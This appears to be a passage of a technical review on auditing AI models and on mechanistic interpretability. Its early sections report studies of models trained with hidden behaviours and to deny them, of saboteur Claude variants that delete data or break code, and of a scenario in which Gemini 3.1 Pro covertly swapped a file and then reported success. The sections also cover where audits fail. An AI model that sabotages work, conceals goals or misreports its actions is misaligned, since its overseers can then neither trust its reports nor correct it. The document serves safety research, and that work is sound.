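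Sheshadri and colleagues' results show that access to a model's internals doesn't always help. They planted 14 behaviors, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They used two ways of planting each behavior and two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about the planted behavior, and they counted a success if any guess was right.

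With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised the rate to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Tools that examined the target's internals helped on some models and hurt on others. The agent also struggled to use the evidence it had. In one case, summaries of test conversations plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agent mistook this for flattery of the user.

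How the researchers trained the target models mattered as much as the tool. The success rate, averaged across tools, was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned it from example conversations and been trained more strongly against confessing. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Developers don't know which group a naturally misaligned model would resemble.

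### Anthropic's test of its own audits

Anthropic audits new Claude models before release. In January 2026 it published *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, in which Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested whether these audits would catch a model that sabotages the company's work. They made five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and two were benign. The saboteurs had not been trained to evade audits.

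An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions, using the same settings as a real audit. A researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly, estimating the probability that a model was a saboteur at more than 97% for each saboteur and less than 50% for each benign model.

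The automated auditor identified only one saboteur by itself. It had almost always flagged sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but the evidence did not show up in its overall report or average scores. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of 2,000 transcripts score 10 for misbehavior and the rest score 2. The average is 2.08, almost the same as for a model with no sabotage. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

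The benign models made the task harder because they misbehaved more than the released Sonnet 4.5. Compared with that model, all three saboteurs would have stood out on average scores. But the saboteurs made the task easier by also doing some damage in coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic and by sometimes stating their intentions openly. Treutlein and colleagues expect it to be much harder to catch a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes, or one that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. The result is good evidence about open sabotage by models like these, but little evidence about concealed sabotage.

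### What a failed search shows

A search that finds nothing is evidence of safety to the extent that it would have found a problem if there were one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and an auditor who would detect it 42% of the time finds nothing. If the auditor never raises false alarms, the chance falls to

(0.10 × 0.58) / (0.10 × 0.58 + 0.90) ≈ 6%.

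With a detection rate of 13%, it falls only to about 9%. Repeating the audit helps less than these figures imply if each attempt misses the same things.

The detection rate also depends on the problem. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, the agent with ordinary chat found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. If the agent never reports a behavior that is absent, a run that doesn't report concern for animal welfare cuts the odds that the model has it by a factor of 16, compared with about 1.4 for deference. An agent that relied on transcripts from a standard set of scenarios did better on deference (41 of 64) and worse on animal welfare (37 of 64). All 56 models had a planted behavior, so these results don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a normal model.

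An audit report is therefore more useful if it includes which planted problems the same method has detected, how rare and well hidden they were, and how often the method wrongly flagged a benign model. A method with a good record can still miss failures unlike the planted ones, and the query lower bound described earlier means that no limited search can rule out every rare failure.

### Why search results are not deployment rates

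A successful search proves that a failure is possible, but it doesn't show how often users will encounter it. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI lab in which a model works as a research agent and has objected to an experiment on welfare grounds. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file so that the experiment would have no effect, then reported that everything had gone well. It interfered covertly in 11 of 20 runs. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 did so in 1 of 20, and ten other models never did.

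The figure of 55% applies to this one scenario, and even there 20 runs leave a 95% interval of roughly 34% to 74%. The rate in deployment is

Σ P(situation) × P(failure | situation),

summed over all the situations that the model meets. A targeted search estimates the second factor for a situation chosen because that factor is high, and provides no estimate of the first. If a comparable situation arose once in a million sessions, it would add about 0.55 failures per million. The total could still be much higher, because the search may have missed more common situations in which the model also fails.

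Comparisons between models have a similar problem. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario by repeatedly adjusting it against a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another model's low rate may only mean that nobody adjusted the scenario against it, so the researchers advise against ranking models by these rates. Treutlein and colleagues consider their audit scores useful for comparing models on the same prompts but meaningless as absolute numbers, because the mix of prompts is arbitrary and adversarial.

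The model may also behave differently outside the simulation. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. There are too few runs to tell whether treating the situation as a possible evaluation affected how often it did so.

To reweight the search results as described earlier for pooled tests, developers would need to know how likely each input was in the search and in deployment. An auditor who keeps adjusting a scenario until something goes wrong doesn't know these probabilities. Developers can instead estimate a deployment rate by drawing a random sample of real use, or by using a search to identify a type of request and then measuring how common that type is. Anthropic's abstractive red-teaming method could help with the second approach. It searches for categories of user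 queries, rather than single prompts, that reliably cause bad behavior.

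## Identifying the algorithm inside a network

Two mechanisms that give the same answers may still compute different intermediate results. Researchers who can read and change a network's activations can use those differences to tell the mechanisms apart. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) did this in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* for a task with four candidate algorithms. They predicted what their measurements would show for each algorithm, then compared those predictions with measurements of trained networks.

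### Composing permutations

A permutation is a reordering of objects. The permutation 42315 moves the first of five objects to position 4 and the fourth to position 1, and leaves the others in place, turning ABCDE into DBCAE. The permutation 12534 moves the third object to position 5, the fourth to position 3 and the fifth to position 4, turning DBCAE into DBAEC. Applied in that order, they have the same effect as the single permutation 32514, which moves A to position 3, B to 2, C to 5, D to 1 and E to 4.

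The network reads a sequence of permutations. After each one, it must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying all of them so far in order. This running result, called the state, has 6 possible values for three objects and 120 for five.

Every permutation can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and its parity is odd or even depending on the number of swaps. The permutation 42315 takes one swap, so it is odd, and 12534 takes two, so it is even. Combining an odd and an even permutation always gives an odd one. Here, applying 42315 and then 12534 gives 32514, which takes three swaps. To find the parity of a state, a network only has to count the odd permutations so far, in any order. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible states.

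Many other tracking tasks, such as evaluating logical expressions, reduce to composing permutations of five objects. In most experiments, Li and colleagues trained Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, on sequences of 100 permutations.

### Probes and activation patching

At each layer, a transformer computes separate activations for each input position. Its attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train, without changing the network, to predict some quantity, such as the state or its parity, from the activations at one layer. If the probe is accurate on new sequences, the activations contain that information in a form the probe can use.

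A network may not use the information that a probe can recover from it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the most recent open one. Probes could partly recover the nesting depth, but accuracy hardly changed when the researchers removed the depth information the probes had found. When they blocked attention from closing positions to the matching opening bracket, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by about 97 percentage points, compared with about one point when they blocked a random connection.

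Activation patching, which showed that the models for long chains relied on the last few relations, tests directly whether a network uses an activation. The researcher runs the network on a "clean" input and stores its activations, then runs it on a "corrupted" input with a different answer. The researcher then runs the corrupted input again, replacing some activations with the stored ones, and measures how far the output moves toward the clean answer.

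Let y be the network's answer to the clean input and y′ its answer to the corrupted one. For any run, the logit difference is

LD = log p(y) − log p(y′),

and the normalized logit difference of a patch is

NLD = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean preference. If LD is 6 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 3.5 after patching, the NLD is 7.5/10 = 0.75. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends the logit difference partly because it can reveal components that push against the right answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that probabilities can mislead because they exaggerate changes near a threshold and hide changes elsewhere.

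Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary. If either of two components can supply the answer alone, corrupting one of them in a clean run has no effect, but restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the answer back. If both are required, corrupting either one breaks the answer, and restoring only one doesn't repair it.

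Li and colleagues used a version called prefix patching. Their clean and corrupted sequences differed only in the first permutation. At a chosen layer, they restored the clean activations at the first t positions and checked whether the final answer recovered. By varying t, they could see how far information about the first permutation had moved along the sequence by that layer.

### What each algorithm predicts

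Suppose a network must compose eight permutations, a₁ to a₈.

A sequential algorithm composes one more permutation at each layer. It has a₁a₂ after layer 1 and a₁a₂a₃ after layer 2, so the number of states a probe can read grows linearly with depth. The information about a₁ moves one position to the right at each layer, and a patch must extend at least as far as that information has moved in order to restore the answer.

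A parallel algorithm finds all the states in a fixed number of layers for a sequence of any length. This is possible with three objects because each permutation corresponds to rotating a triangle and possibly then flipping it, and a flip reverses the direction of later rotations. A network can count the earlier flips to find the direction of each rotation and then add up the rotations, at all positions at once. With this algorithm, a probe should become accurate at every position after the same layer. After that layer, the last position already holds the corrupted answer, so patching earlier positions has no effect.

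An associative algorithm works because grouping doesn't change the result: a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄). After layer 1, each position holds the product of the last two permutations, so position 8 holds a₇a₈. After layer 2, position 8 holds a₅a₆a₇a₈, and after layer 3 it holds the product of all eight. The span doubles at each layer, so seven layers are enough for 100 permutations. The information about a₁ that the final answer depends on starts at position 1 and is at position 2 after layer 1, position 4 after layer 2 and position 8 after layer 3.

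In a parity-associative algorithm, a few early layers compute the parity at every position by counting the odd permutations, and the network composes the remaining information associatively. The patching result therefore depends on the choice of corrupted sequence. If the clean and corrupted answers have the same parity, the patching pattern looks associative. If their parities differ, the last position holds the wrong parity after the early layers, and no patch to earlier positions can correct it.

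The table gives the predictions for a sequence of T permutations.

| Algorithm | Share of states a probe can read after layer l | Parity probe | Shortest prefix that restores the clean answer at layer l |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | (l + 1)/T | Improves with the state probe or stays at chance | l + 1 positions |
| Parallel | All, after a fixed layer | Perfect after a fixed layer | A short one at first, then only the whole sequence |
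| Associative | 2^l/T | Improves with the state probe or stays at chance | 2^l positions |
| Parity-associative | 2^l/T | Perfect after a fixed early layer | 2^l positions if parities match, otherwise as for parallel |

A parity probe can distinguish the associative algorithm from the parity-associative one, and so can patches between sequences whose answers have opposite parity. State probes and patches between sequences whose answers have the same parity can't distinguish them. Opposite-parity pairs serve the same purpose as separating items, except that the candidates differ in an internal measurement instead of an answer.

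Writing the predictions down before seeing the results matters because probing and patching produce many numbers, and a researcher who has already seen them can usually think of an algorithm that fits. A prediction made in advance can turn out to be wrong. The sequential, parallel and associative algorithms came from earlier work. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for the parity-associative algorithm and say it helps explain what real networks do, so early results may have suggested it. The case for it therefore depends more on additional evidence than on its fit to the patching pattern.

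### What the networks had learned

Li and colleagues found the associative pattern in some networks and the parity-associative pattern in others, with both three and five objects. Probing and patching indicated the same pattern in each network. None of the networks showed the sequential or the parallel pattern. Accuracy was already evidence against the sequential algorithm, since Pythia-160M has only 12 layers and could not compose 100 permutations at one per layer.

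The attention heads provided further evidence. A network would need to attend to odd permutations to count them. In a parity-associative network for three objects, one head attended significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. In the corresponding associative network, no head did so at more than about 3% of the lengths.

Li and colleagues stress that the patterns are necessary but not sufficient for the algorithms, since a network using some other procedure could produce the same patterns. They also left open how the parity-associative networks compose the information that parity leaves out.

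Two networks that differed only in the order of their training data could learn different algorithms, one associative and the other parity-associative. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the two, with or without pretraining. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if pretrained and the parity-associative one if trained from scratch. Model size had little effect on which algorithm a model learned.

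The algorithm a network used affected its performance on long sequences, and associative networks generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than parity-associative networks. Both kinds were almost perfect up to some length and then deteriorated sharply. In associative networks, accuracy on the state and on its parity fell below 98% at the same length. In parity-associative networks, accuracy on the parity stayed high up to a greater length than accuracy on the state.

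An experiment with five GPT-2 models shows how a held-out test could miss this difference. Li and colleagues trained the models on the first 10 permutations of each sequence, then on the first 25, 50 and 100. After the 25-permutation stage, all five were perfect at length 25, so a test at that length would have given them the same score. The two associative models could also handle length 50, but the three parity-associative models could not.

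Using a simple counting rule does not by itself make the parity-associative algorithm a shortcut. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, warn against inferring from one crude component that the whole mechanism is unsound. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92 and another computes that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. Parity is likewise always correct, but it gives only part of the answer. The networks that failed on longer sequences were weak at computing the rest.

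### Steering the choice of algorithm

If computing parity is part of the parity-associative algorithm, teaching a network to compute parity first should make it more likely to learn that algorithm. Li and colleagues trained networks to predict only the parity of the state, then trained them on the full task. GPT-2 and Pythia models trained this way from scratch learned the parity-associative algorithm, as did pretrained Pythia models, which usually learn the associative algorithm.

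Another preliminary task had the opposite effect. The researchers trained new networks to predict the next word in generated documents whose "words" were permutations of three objects. There were four topics, each of which favored certain words. When these networks moved on to composing permutations, they always learned the associative algorithm. As a control, other networks first trained on documents of randomly chosen permutations. This left the proportions of the two algorithms unchanged, so extra training on the same symbols was not enough to cause the shift.

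The parity result is easier to interpret because it follows from the algorithm's proposed structure. That structure does not explain why topics should favor the associative algorithm. For these comparisons, the researchers also classified networks by their errors early in training instead of repeating the full probing and patching on each one.

### Networks that track only part of the state

A low score can also reveal a mechanism if the candidate mechanisms predict exact scores. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained transformers on similar tasks and measured their accuracy at positions beyond the length where they could still give exact states. Four objects have 24 possible states, and parity narrows these to 12. A network that computes the parity correctly and picks evenly among the remaining states would be right 1/12 of the time, or 8.3%, twice the chance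 rate. The trained networks' accuracy was almost exactly this.

The same calculation works for groups where parity plays no role. One task used only the even permutations of four objects. These 12 states fall into three classes of four, and a network can find the class without knowing the order of the permutations. A trained network identified the right class 99.96% of the time and the right state 24.98% of the time, very close to the predicted 1/4. It had learned a summary that ignores order, and beyond the range where it was exact, it had almost no information about which of the four states in the class was correct. Seen alone, the 25% could be mistaken for evidence that the network had partly learned to compose permutations.

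Zhang and Li confirmed this by shuffling the earlier permutations, which hardly changed the predictions. They also proved that, when permutations are drawn uniformly at random from the whole group, the best accuracy possible without using order approaches one divided by the class size as sequences get longer. Longer training did not always help. After five million updates, a network for four objects was still exact only on sequences of up to about nine permutations.

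Recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and carry a state forward, learned other partial summaries while learning the full task. On even permutations of five objects, they at one stage tracked the positions of only two objects. There are 5 × 4 = 20 ways to place two objects, and each leaves three possible even permutations, so accuracy at that stage was about one third.

Patching showed that the networks used this summary. Zhang and Li found directions in each network's internal state that distinguished the 20 classes. There were three such directions in four of the networks and seven in the other two. They copied only the components along those directions from a donor sequence into another sequence and let the network continue. Over the next 50 positions, 90.0% to 99.9% of its predictions followed the donor's class, correctly updated by the new inputs. When they copied everything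 except those components, 89.1% to 99.9% of predictions still followed the original class. Patching the summary is a more demanding test than restoring a single answer, because the copied components have to produce correct predictions at many later positions.

### Turning an internal finding into new test items

Looking inside a network can also reveal a rival mechanism that nobody had listed in advance. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied pretrained models on short texts about seven boxes. Each text gives the boxes' contents, describes objects being added, removed or moved, and ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the", which the model must complete.

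Like Li and colleagues, Tang and colleagues wrote down hypotheses and the probe results they would expect under each. If a model updates all the boxes as it reads, probes at the end of the text should be able to locate every object. In CodeLlama-13B, these probes were right for fewer than 30% of the mentioned objects, with chance at about 12%. Probes that only classified whether an object was in the queried box reached nearly 90%, with chance at about 50%. The model therefore seems to collect the relevant facts when it reaches the question, without maintaining a full record. Tang and colleagues also found no sign that it applied the changes one after another across layers. They suspect their result differs from Li and colleagues' because the box texts name the affected objects explicitly.

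The model's handling of removals was more surprising. When a text said to remove the jar from Box 2, the model marked the word "jar", which later made the model less likely to name a jar in any box. Erasing this mark often brought the jar back into the model's answers, but a similar change at the box number had no effect. The standard test could not expose the problem because each kind of object appeared only once, so removing the jar from every box gave the same answer as removing it from Box 2.

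Tang and colleagues then wrote texts on which the two mechanisms produce different outputs. The table shows how often each model wrongly left out the object and, in those cases, how often erasing the mark restored it.

| New situation | CodeLlama-13B: left out | Restored | Llama-3.1-70B: left out | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
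| Remove a pill from one box when another box also has a pill | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Remove a peach and later put one back | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The failures appear in the models' ordinary answers, so they confirm the main prediction without relying on the probes. The 70-billion-parameter model almost never failed when an object returned, so a permanent mark does not fully explain its behavior. In CodeLlama, erasing the mark often did not correct the answer in these cases, perhaps because the model must also work out which instruction came last.

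### A sentiment classifier that used actors' names

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used patching to find where a network processes a shortcut they had planted. They trained GPT-2 to classify short extracts from movie reviews as positive or negative. They inserted an actor's name into about 0.3% of the training reviews, using one actor for positive reviews and another for negative ones. A model that used the names would score slightly higher on an in-distribution test.

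To measure the effect, the researchers changed only the name in each test review. The table gives the average accuracy of four models.

| Review | Name planted in positive reviews | Original name | Name planted in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

Swapping only the name in a review changed many classifications. When the planted names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, accuracy on negative reviews with the misleading name fell below 8% in all four models.

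The name swaps showed that the model used the names. To find out how, Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching in which the researcher also chooses which later components receive the changed activation. They compared reviews containing a planted name with the same reviews containing a neutral name of equal length. The name affected the label mainly through a few attention heads in the last layers, which they call Label Heads. Those heads relied on information about the name that earlier layers had added.

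Two further tests measured how much of the effect comes through this route. The model got 83.1% of positive reviews right with a neutral name and 63.5% with the name from negative reviews. When the researchers kept the neutral name but copied in the route's activations from the run with the negative-review name, accuracy fell to 72.1%, a little over half of the full drop. In the second test, switching off the Label Heads cut the average accuracy loss caused by a misleading name from 30 percentage points to 6, while accuracy with the original names changed by less than one point.

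An auditor looking for a natural shortcut would not know which names to swap. The researchers developed a scoring method that finds the heads with the strongest influence on the label and traces that influence back to individual words. In a review without a planted name, it gave its highest score to the "10" in "Rating: 4/10". In another, it picked out part of the name "Tarantino", which may be a natural shortcut. Swapping the director's name in many reviews would test whether it is one.

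Rare shortcuts are harder to locate this way. When Eshuijs and colleagues planted the names in fewer reviews, the effect was spread over more components. At the lowest frequencies, the most important head responded almost identically to planted and neutral names.

### Scoring a model with rules about its internals

*Beyond Accuracy* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) proposes turning internal tests into a pass rate that developers could report alongside accuracy. Its example is translating English requests into SQL, a language for querying databases. A user might ask for the "url from safekeeping copy" when the table is called "backup" and the column is called "website". The model should look up the real names in the schema, a description of the database's tables and columns.

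The researchers trained two copies of a 33-million-parameter language model, one with the schema in every prompt and one without it. The copy trained without schemas could not learn the lookup, but it could learn which column names usually go with which English words. Tested without schemas, it got 93.5% of the table and column names right, compared with 99.1% for the copy trained with schemas.

The internal evaluation used 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one schema word. As before, the researchers measured the model's preference for the correct name over the alternative as a logit difference. The effect of changing the word is

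Δ = LD_clean − LD_corrupted.

A pair counts as a pass only if it meets three rules:

- Sensitivity: changing the schema word must shift the preference by more than 0.4.
- Recovery: restoring the clean activation of that word at a single layer must undo at least 90% of the shift.
- Consistency: the layer that most often achieves this across all pairs must also achieve it for this pair.

The model trained with schemas passed on 76% of the pairs and the other model on 59%. Habibi and colleagues contrast this 17-point gap with a gap of about 5 points in accuracy on table and column names alone. On whole queries, the models' accuracy was 94.0% and 72.1%, so ordinary accuracy already separated them by 22 points.

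The 59% is a more serious problem, because the model that scored it lacked the intended algorithm. One pass on a randomly chosen pair multiplies the odds that a model has the intended algorithm by only 0.76/0.59, or about 1.3. A developer with a single model that scored 59% would also have no obvious way to interpret the score, whereas Habibi and colleagues had trained a comparison model whose history they knew.

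The rules partly explain the high rate. A model can meet the sensitivity rule by reacting to the changed word without using it to look up the column name. The recovery rule is a weak additional test at early layers because the two prompts differ only in the schema word. Restoring that word before the first layer would turn the corrupted run into the clean one, and restoring it slightly later may come close. For the model trained with schemas, 89% of the passing pairs had their best recovery in the first three layers.

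The gap between the two models also depended on the replacement word. When the replacement was a synonym, their pass rates were 55% and 25% for words that had been column names in training, and 80% and 45% for other words. When it was an unrelated word, the models were only 5 to 10 points apart, perhaps because an out-of-place word affects almost any language model. A set made up only of synonyms would therefore have distinguished them better.

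A simpler test would change the column name in the schema. A model that looks up the name should then write the new one in its query, while a model that relies on learned associations should keep the old one. The sensitivity rule is weaker because it counts a shift in preference even when the answer stays the same. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds need calibration on models with known mechanisms, although the model trained with schemas stayed 10 to 20 points ahead under the alternatives they tried.

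## Where evidence from inside the network falls short

Researchers can study the same networks in detail and still disagree about which algorithm the networks use. One such dispute concerns modular addition, in which counting restarts at zero on reaching some number n. On a clock, n is 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, or 10 + 3 = 1.

### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Many of these networks represented the numbers as evenly spaced points on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the networks used the circle in two different ways.

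The first way, called Clock, adds angles. On a 12-hour clock face, each hour is 30°, so 10 + 3 becomes 300° + 90° = 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or one o'clock. To add angles, a network has to multiply coordinates, and attention can do this.

The second way, Pizza, averages the two points and uses the position of the midpoint. The pairs 12 and 1, 5 and 8, and 10 and 3 add up to 1, and their midpoints lie on the line from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. Every other sum has its own line through the center, so a network can find the answer by checking which line is nearest to the midpoint. This fails for numbers directly opposite each other on the face. For example, 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10, but both midpoints are at the center, where all the lines cross.

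If consecutive numbers are an angle w apart on the circle, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest at the right answer, but the extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks toward zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. One Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, and 91.4% with three.

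Networks of both kinds reached 100% accuracy on held-out sums, so Zhong and colleagues needed other measurements to tell them apart. They first measured how similarly the answer's score responds to small changes in each of the two inputs. The similarity was 99% in a typical Pizza network, which averages the inputs and so treats them alike, and 33% in a typical Clock network. They also measured the share of variation in the right answer's score that does not depend on the difference between a and b. This was 0.17 in the Pizza network and 0.85 in the Clock network. Networks tended to switch from Pizza to Clock as the researchers increased the role of attention. Only about a third of the one-layer networks had clearly circular representations, and Zhong and colleagues left the other solutions largely unexplained.

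### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same, more abstract algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders when divided by several small numbers. Suppose a sum modulo 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Of the 91 possible values, 13 fit the first remainder and 7 fit the second, but only 10 fits both.

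A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors that could give exact information about the answer. McCracken and colleagues found that neurons instead respond to groups of numbers close together on one of the circles. Each circle roughly narrows down the candidates, and several circles together identify the answer. The team found this pattern in both of Zhong and colleagues' types of transformer and in simpler networks. They compare this to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph that programmers can implement with different data structures.

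Later that year, largely the same group went further. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock algorithm does not arise in practice. They downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' trained networks, one Clock and one Pizza, and examined the first layer of neurons after attention. If the Clock network had already added the angles, its activations for all the input pairs should have formed a circle. In both networks they formed a filled disc, which is what adding the two points would produce. Both networks also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as distinctive of Pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results, with a small but statistically significant difference between the two types.

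These findings make it doubtful that the Clock network adds angles before its first layer of neurons. The two networks still differ, since Zhong and colleagues' measurements on them were far apart. Part of the disagreement is about how much two networks must differ before they count as using different algorithms.

Whether these networks use the intended mechanism therefore depends on how much detail an evaluator includes when stating it. Both networks have the mechanism if it is stated as "combine several periodic clues until one answer remains", but at most one of them does, and possibly neither, if it is stated as "add the angles". *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formalizes the general point that an interpretation depends on a level of abstraction, so changing the level gives a different interpretation of the same network. At the most detailed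 level, the network's own circuit is a perfectly faithful but useless interpretation of itself.

As with the two correct tests for primes, whether a network uses Clock or Pizza matters mainly to someone who plans to modify it. When Zhong and colleagues left only one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for particular values of a − b, while the Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b.

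### Many explanations of one network

Even at a fixed level of description, several explanations can fit one network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give every right answer when the rest is removed, and found 85. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in a way that was consistent with its activations. On average, each circuit allowed about 536 complete sets of labels.

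The same neuron can be labeled in more than one way. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one input is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if a researcher counts activations above 0.5 as "on", and AND if the threshold is 1.5. Both labels are acceptable as long as the researcher can label the later neurons to match.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

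XOR has only four possible inputs, so it puts few constraints on an explanation. The evidence is mixed on whether the problem shrinks in more realistic networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. But the number fell when they trained one network to compute up to four functions at once, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause.

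In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in GPT-2, a pretrained language model. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Ana". They searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with all others switched off, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. The first two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and with either one, GPT-2 ranked the right name above the other every time. The two sets shared only 96 connections, about as many as expected by chance.

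Without the first set of connections, the network did no better than guessing, even though 1,193 of the second set's connections were still in place. Someone who had found only the first set might have taken this result to mean that the set was indispensable, so a standard check of whether a circuit is necessary can give the wrong impression.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid ways to do the task, and that these ways coexist in normal operation. Their evidence is stronger for the first claim than for the second. They ran each set of connections with everything else set to zero, a state the intact network never enters. This shows that each set can do the task alone, but not how much the intact network relies on it.

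Different tasks can also appear to share a circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that one method returned the same components of Google's Gemma-2 models for Boolean logic and for completing sentences with a name. The circuits for different tasks barely overlapped at the level of single neurons, except for two closely related sets of questions. A researcher who compared only the larger components could wrongly conclude that the models handle logic and names in the same way.

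### When the mapping does the work

A claim that a network implements an algorithm requires a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing such claims. For the sentences about Ana and Ben, the algorithm might have one intermediate variable for whether the giver is mentioned first or second. The researcher changes this variable in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change to the network's activations, and checks whether the algorithm and the network now give the same name. The share of matching answers is the interchange intervention accuracy.

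Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is empty if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. Any algorithm that solves a task then maps perfectly onto any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- Some setting of each layer's activations can produce each possible output.
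- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain how this can happen. If the activations identify the sentence, a flexible mapping can compute from them who the giver is. If every output is reachable, the mapping can also set the activations to values that produce whatever name the algorithm requires. The mapping then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

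Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice, even without the last assumption. They trained flexible mappings on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The mappings reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy at every model size, even when the models had their random initial weights and could not do the task.

One response is to allow only linear mappings, which can only rotate the activations before picking out a variable. These came close to a perfect score on the 410-million-parameter model only once it had been fully trained, so they separated a model that had learned the task from one that had not. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and researchers have found exceptions. If a linear mapping fails and a flexible one succeeds, the network may store the variable in a nonlinear form, or the flexible mapping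 may have computed the variable itself. Running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network helps to distinguish these cases, because a high score there must come from the mapping.

Another reply is to test the mapping on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem proves only that a perfect mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on unseen inputs. But they measured their scores on held-out examples, so the mappings for untrained networks had already passed an in-distribution test. Like a model, a mapping needs to be tested on sentence types that differ systematically from those used to fit it.

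Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers may not need a unique explanation if the one they have predicts the network's behavior and lets them control it. This is a reasonable standard for an evaluator, as long as the predictions cover the situations that matter. If two explanations predict different answers on some inputs, testing the model on those inputs can decide between them.

### Limits on what an intervention can separate

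An evaluator who can intervene on a model may still be using the wrong interventions. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that judge whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Many of these detectors edit the question or the reasoning and record how the answer changes. Their verdict depends only on the model's responses to a fixed family of edits, so two mechanisms that produce the same responses must get the same verdict.

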